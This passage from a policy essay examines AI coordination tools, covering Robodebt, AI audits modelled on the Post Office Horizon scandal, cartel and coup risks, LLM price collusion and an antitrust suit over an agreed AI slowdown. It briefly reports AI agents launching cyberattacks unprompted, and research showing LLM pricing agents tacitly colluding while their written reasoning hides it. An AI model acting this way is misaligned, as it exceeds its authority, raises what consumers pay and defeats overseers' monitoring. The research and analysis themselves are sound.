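5. The government records the case and informs the UN.

The whole process should take 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent. These deadlines are voluntary, and the government can ignore the UN. An operator can also ignore an official who lacks legal authority, so the IEA recommends giving officials clear legal authority to demand information and repairs.

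The United States has plenty of technical expertise, but its response rate of 2% is one of the lowest, according to UN figures that the campaign group Earthworks cites in *Big oil's big methane is still a big problem*. Its Super Emitter Program created a legal route from detection to action by requiring operators to investigate large leaks that approved outside groups report. In October 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would propose ending the programme, as Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* reports. Ending it would remove operators' duty to investigate those leaks, and better satellites can't make up for that.

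### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of a government automating penalties without proof. Benefit recipients reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office recorded what employers paid them over the year. Officials had long compared the two and investigated mismatches. In 2015, the government began to automate this process. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, or could not find old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

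Many people on benefits have uneven incomes, which makes this calculation badly wrong. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, goes on benefits and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software calculates a debt of A$6,500 when the person owes nothing.

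The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

The main failure was treating a mismatch between two sets of records as proof, rather than as a reasonable clue, and making recipients disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. Checking each case had been the slow and expensive part of the old process. Dropping those checks let the government go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and accounted for much of the expected saving.

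Appeals should have stopped the scheme, but they came too late for most people. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that average income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have affected every case, and kept using the method for everyone else. It gave up the method only in 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

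The factory example shows why a right of appeal is not enough. If the agency automatically fined all 670 flagged factories, it would wrongly fine 490. If a fifth of those owners appealed and won, the other 392 would still have to pay. From the 98 successful appeals, the agency might conclude that 15% of its fines were wrong, when the true figure was 73%. People who are poor, ill or afraid of officials are probably less likely to appeal, so an agency that judges its accuracy by appeals may make its worst mistakes without noticing. It could estimate its error rate better by thoroughly checking a random sample of cases before it issues any fines.

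The government could still have used average incomes to choose which recipients to ask about their earnings. An official would then have needed payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question before claiming a debt. This would have been slower and recovered less money, but much of the money Robodebt recovered was never owed.

### Comparing a government's claims with its records

Governments break rules too, and citizens have few ways to check what an institution says about itself. Officials can delay or evade freedom of information requests, and public inquiries usually start after the damage is done. AI could make routine checks affordable by reading far more documents than human auditors can.

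In the simplest version, an existing watchdog would use AI to search records that it already has the right to see. A more ambitious system would work continuously:

1. The institution regularly deposits its emails, reports, complaints and other records in a sealed computer system, which lets the AI search them without giving people general access.
2. The AI collects the institution's public claims from press releases, budgets and official filings.
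3. It compares the claims with the records, and looks for decisions that bypassed normal procedures.
4. It investigates possible contradictions further, and reports the serious ones to human reviewers.

The British Post Office scandal is a good test of what such a system might catch. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches. Bugs in the software could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and by 2015 it had prosecuted around 700 people, some of whom went to prison for thefts that had never happened.

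For years, the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable and that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's records contradicted both claims. Its engineers kept logs of known errors, and some engineers could change branch accounts remotely. In 2010, staff from the two organisations discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, revealing the bug risked affecting legal cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. That November, a court jailed Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster who had blamed the software for her losses.

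An AI system with both the note and the Post Office's public statements could probably have spotted the contradiction. It might also have noticed that many subpostmasters were reporting similar unexplained losses, although the Post Office's helpline staff often told callers that nobody else had the problem. But an AI that checked the prosecutions only against Horizon's accounts would have found that everything matched, because the accounts were wrong. It would have needed the error logs and complaints as well.

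Many of these records belonged to Fujitsu, so a law that gave a watchdog access only to the Post Office's files would have left a large gap. Governments buy much of their software from private companies, so contracts would have to require those companies to deposit their records too. An institution that wanted to hide something could also make important decisions by phone, or alter documents before depositing them. Copying documents automatically as people create them would make alterations harder, but it wouldn't capture conversations.

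False accusations are another danger. Suppose a department deposits 200,000 documents a year. If the AI wrongly flags one document in 1,000, reviewers get about four false alarms a week, which is manageable. If it wrongly flags one in 20, they get about 190 a week and will probably start ignoring them. Publishing the flags without review would be worse, because any large organisation makes mistakes and contradicts itself, and an opponent could use these ordinary errors to ruin its reputation. Before publishing a contradiction, a watchdog should therefore let the institution explain it and provide further records.

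Researchers could test these tools on old cases whose documents are now public. For Horizon, they could give the AI only the records that existed in 2005 or 2010 and see whether it flagged a problem. They would also need records from similar organisations without a scandal, because a tool that flags every organisation would pass the first test. Current models' training data includes information about Horizon, so the researchers would have to change the names and other details that might identify the case.

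Voluntary trials will tend to miss the institutions with the most to hide, since they have the most reason to refuse. It may be better to start with bodies that already have legal access, such as the inspectors general who oversee American government agencies. An inspector general could use AI to check whether an agency had good reasons for withholding documents from the public. Success might persuade legislators to require wider access, though they would have to overcome opposition from the agencies concerned.

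Even a perfect alarm would not necessarily have freed the subpostmasters. In 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The Court of Appeal did not overturn the first large group of convictions until 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The Post Office had been the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases, so a warning that went only to its managers reached the people with the most to lose by acting on it. A watchdog's AI would have needed to alert someone outside the Post Office who could stop a prosecution, and to make sure the defendants' lawyers saw the evidence.

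## Harmful uses of coordination tools

A price-fixing cartel has a collective action problem. All its members earn more if they keep prices high, but each can win customers by secretly charging less. They have to divide the market, check one another's sales and punish cheats, and they can't enforce the agreement in court because it is illegal. Tools that help countries or neighbours cooperate could also help the cartel do this.

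The method that let three chemical companies add up their output without revealing their separate figures would also let a cartel check that its members were keeping to a joint limit. Criminals could use escrow and AI arbitrators to trade with strangers they have no reason to trust.

Coup plotters are in a stag hunt. An officer who dislikes the government may be willing to act if enough others do, but asking them is dangerous. If each colleague has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, an officer who approaches 20 has only a 36% chance of avoiding exposure. A confidential service that revealed names only once enough people had pledged would remove much of this risk. It would do the same for citizens who want to resist a dictator, and Forethought notes that tyrants have often tried to stop people from finding one another.

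Forethought also worries that automated deals might gradually weaken people's incentive to behave well, which often comes from depending on the goodwill of others. The villagers' behavior is a small piece of evidence for this, since they took more under an imposed limit than after talking to each other.

### Which tools to favour

For these reasons, Forethought considers it risky to speed up coordination tools in general. It prefers "defence-favoured" tools, which help society protect itself more than they help people who want to exploit others. A tool's risk depends partly on its secrecy, since confidential tools are the easiest to abuse, and partly on the size of the groups it helps. Olson argued that small groups with a clear common interest can often organise already, and Forethought warns that some tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it. A tool that mainly helps large,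 scattered groups is less likely to do this.

| Tool | Helpful use | Harmful use | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open facilitation | A town agrees on a traffic plan | Few, while the discussion is public | Keeping the discussion public |
| Loophole search | Lawmakers repair a draft law | A leader finds a way around the constitution | Giving everyone access |
| Confidential matching | Dissidents find allies | Criminals find accomplices | Hard to limit without exposing the dissidents |
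| Confidential verification | States check a treaty | A cartel checks its quotas | Serving only agreements that a regulator can read |
| Binding commitments | A buyer guarantees payment | An extortionist makes a threat believable | Requiring consent from everyone at risk |

Forethought still expects that building some versions of these tools will do more good than harm, for three reasons.

One argument for developing coordination tools despite their harmful uses is that the benefits are very large, and include helping the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. This is a good argument for treaty verification, but a weak one for a service that secretly matches anonymous strangers, because society can have treaty verification without such a service. The tools also help against plotters only if the plotters' opponents get them in time.

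Forethought also argues that cautious developers should start early and influence the designs, because it expects someone to build the tools anyway, probably with less care. This is convincing for automated negotiation and arbitration, which businesses will pay for, but less so for confidential verification, because Forethought itself doubts that commercial demand will be enough to fund it. If a charity pays for such a tool, the tool might not have existed otherwise, so the charity would bear more responsibility for its misuse.

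The remaining argument is that some applications, such as transparent facilitation and widely available tools for analysing rules, are safe for nearly anyone to use. This is hard to dispute, but these applications are only a small part of the field, and their safety also depends on how people use them. A cartel, for example, could run the same facilitation software in secret. Forethought says it is not yet confident which tools are best, and treats the overall balance of harms and benefits as an open question.

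### Algorithms that keep prices high

Companies can also end up with cartel prices without agreeing to anything. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at 15 cents above cost, earning €750 each. If one cuts its price by a cent, it takes all the customers and earns €1,400 a day until the other responds. In the price war that follows, each earns 5 cents a litre, or €250 a day.

The station that cuts its price therefore gains €650 a day until its rival responds, then loses €500 a day during the price war. If the rival takes a week to respond, the gain is €4,550, and the price war has to last more than nine days to wipe it out. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the gain is at most €27, and 80 minutes of price war are enough. As in Fearon's model of treaties, fast detection makes cooperation easier to sustain, but here the stations are cooperating to keep prices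 high, so drivers pay more.

Economists have studied this possibility for decades. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the research to 1999 work on automated sellers, and cites a 2016 study that found repricing software widespread on Amazon's marketplace. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have produced high rewards. The programs could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

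Assad and colleagues then looked for the effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how the stations set prices. Margins rose at these stations only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is what we would expect if the software weakened competition. If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

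*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models don't need this training because they can follow ordinary written instructions in many kinds of market. In some of the first experiments, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could make a large difference. *Institutional AI* describes another experiment, in which simulated companies run by language models divided markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

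Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal price collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose explanations best matched how it actually set prices still kept them above the competitive level in both kinds of market.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or very similar agents in highly simplified markets, while real companies differ in their models, instructions and information. The German evidence comes from a real market but concerns older software. It is therefore reasonable to expect some collusion by language models, but too early to say how much it will cost consumers.

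The law is poorly suited to this kind of collusion. The main American rule against cartels applies to agreements, and two programs may learn to match each other's prices without an agreement. A regulator could instead test pricing software in simulated markets before companies use it, though the software might behave differently against real competitors.

### An agreement to slow down AI

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Supporters of a slowdown would describe such an agreement as an attempt to protect the public.

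Anthropic's chief executive had made the case for protection six days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also pointed to cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out without being asked. He thought an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time well. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so he proposed that companies coordinate, with government support where the law makes this difficult.

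The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), their evidence includes public replies in which the heads of the other companies supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The subscribers object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

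AI companies' public support for a slowdown is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but a slowdown would need something closer to a contract to work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but also help to prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. In a proposal by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead discusses, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange these pauses.

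| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | High | They have agreed to limit what they supply |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

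American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Even if a court did weigh an agreement to pause, it might not count safety as a benefit. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

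Suppose a six-month pause costs each of 100 million subscribers $5 a month in improvements they would otherwise have had, or $3 billion. If the pause also reduces the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point, that reduction is worth $10 billion to society. A court that considered only competition would count only the $3 billion loss. The companies might also save money by racing less, so a pause could both protect the public and raise their profits.

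That possibility is why many people distrust the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from it while lobbying for new rules (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026), however, supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

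The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey by a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most of those who replied, whose number the Chamber doesn't give, opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social and economic goals soon would too. A third preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

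Guidance offers companies limited protection, because subscribers and state attorneys general can sue even if federal regulators approve of a plan. A law that required a pause under defined conditions would be safer for the companies and would leave the decision with elected officials. But it would be slow, and established companies could lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals. If companies coordinate in the meantime, their agreement would be easier to defend if it were public, covered specific dangers, ended on a fixed date and had an independent auditor, though a court might still reject it.

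### Threats that carry themselves out

Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. Forethought fears that this could start a race to extort others. Suppose a country threatens to divert a river unless its neighbour downstream pays $5 billion. Diverting the river would cost the neighbour $10 billion and the country $1 billion. The neighbour can refuse, since the country would lose money by carrying out the threat. But if an automatic system will divert the river unless the money arrives, refusing would cost the neighbour $10 billion, so it is better off paying the $5 billion.

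The neighbour could protect itself by making a binding promise never to pay, as long as it did so first and made sure everyone knew. Each country therefore has a reason to commit before the other. If both commit at the same time, the system diverts the river and both lose.

Companies that run escrow and automatic enforcement could refuse any contract that would penalise someone who hasn't agreed to it. This rule would allow a deposit, because the person who might lose the money chose to put it up, but it would block the threat to divert the river, which would penalise people who hadn't agreed to it.

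A rule against threats would also exclude some useful ones. For example, the Montreal Protocol barred trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and defensive alliances threaten to retaliate against attackers. An international body could approve exceptions, but its members would then argue about which threats were legitimate. The rule also can't stop people from using a blockchain that nobody controls.

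### Mistakes that become permanent

Stronger commitments are harder to correct. Forethought worries that humanity could lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them well. The ozone treaty's negotiators exempted chemicals used as raw materials because they greatly underestimated how much would escape. Governments can still amend that exemption, but they couldn't if they had handed enforcement to a program that nobody could change.

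One remedy is to have agreements expire unless the parties renew them. This forces a review, and nobody has to persuade the people who benefit from a bad rule to repeal it. But an expiry date also makes the agreement less reassuring. A country that would need ten years to rebuild its missiles has good reason not to scrap them for a treaty that could lapse in five. Parties also have less to lose by cheating as the expiry date approaches.

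A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring long notice before anyone leaves. If rebuilding takes ten years, ten years' notice would give each country time to respond, but it would also keep everyone in a bad treaty for another decade. Parties could also make technical rules easy to change and central promises hard to change. They would still have to decide which rules are technical, and a party might use a technical change to weaken a central promise.

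### Monitoring that governments turn on citizens

A system that can find a secret weapons laboratory can probably also find a secret opposition meeting. This is especially worrying for the very thorough policing that Bostrom thinks some technologies might require, but it also applies to narrower systems. For example, a government could use logs of everything that AI chips do to detect an illegal training run, but it might also use them to see what its critics had asked a chatbot.

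The safest design is to monitor things instead of people where possible. For example, a satellite can measure methane from a gas well without recording how the well's owner votes. When a system has to hold personal records, structured transparency can limit the questions that officials ask. Every search might need approval from a court, a parliamentary committee and an independent auditor. If a government has a 30% chance of gaining control of each one, and these chances are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of controlling all three.

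Requiring three bodies to approve each search of stored records slows down honest investigations. If each body wrongly refuses 5% of justified searches, about 14% of them will be blocked. The requirement also fails to protect people if one leader can appoint the members of all three bodies. Deleting records after, say, 30 days is more reliable, because a future government can't search data that no longer exists. But investigators would then lose evidence about plots that took months to prepare.

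Stronger privacy can also make harmful coordination harder to detect. Forethought discusses AI systems that would learn what people want and introduce them to possible partners. If too many people can see this information, governments and companies could use it to harass or exploit users, but complete privacy could let criminals find each other unnoticed. Forethought suggests filtering who can see what, but is unsure how best to solve the problem.

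### Who gets the tools first

Whether a tool does more harm than good may depend on who gets it first. Businesses have a commercial incentive to buy systems that make negotiation, arbitration and networking cheaper. Governments and large, loosely organised groups have a weaker incentive, and Forethought expects diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than companies do. Computing could also be expensive when thousands of people take part. Companies might therefore learn to coordinate with each other before regulators can detect it or customers can organise a response.

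The slow adopters have a public goods problem. Suppose a negotiation tool costs £1 million to build and would save each of five companies £400,000. They can share the cost and still save £1 million in total. Now suppose a system for verifying a treaty costs £20 million and is worth 50p to each of 60 million people. It is worth £30 million in total, but nobody will pay £20 million for a benefit of 50p, and collecting from everyone separately would be impractical.

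Public or charitable funding would do the most good for work with widespread benefits that no company can charge for, such as verifying treaties, testing whether an AI mediator is neutral, and running trials with watchdogs that already have access to government records. It would do less good for tools that help companies close deals, because customers will pay for those anyway. Competition authorities may deserve priority, since better ways to detect collusion would make other coordination tools safer to release.

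A government that pays for monitoring may later want to use it for other purposes, and a charity that funds coordination tools can influence how a society makes decisions without answering to voters. Funders can reduce these risks by publishing designs, paying independent teams to look for ways to abuse a tool, and making further funding depend on the results. Published designs also help people who want to misuse a tool, so funders may sometimes have to share details only with independent reviewers. They could also start with small trials where a failure would be easy to reverse, although waiting for the results may let companies get even further ahead.
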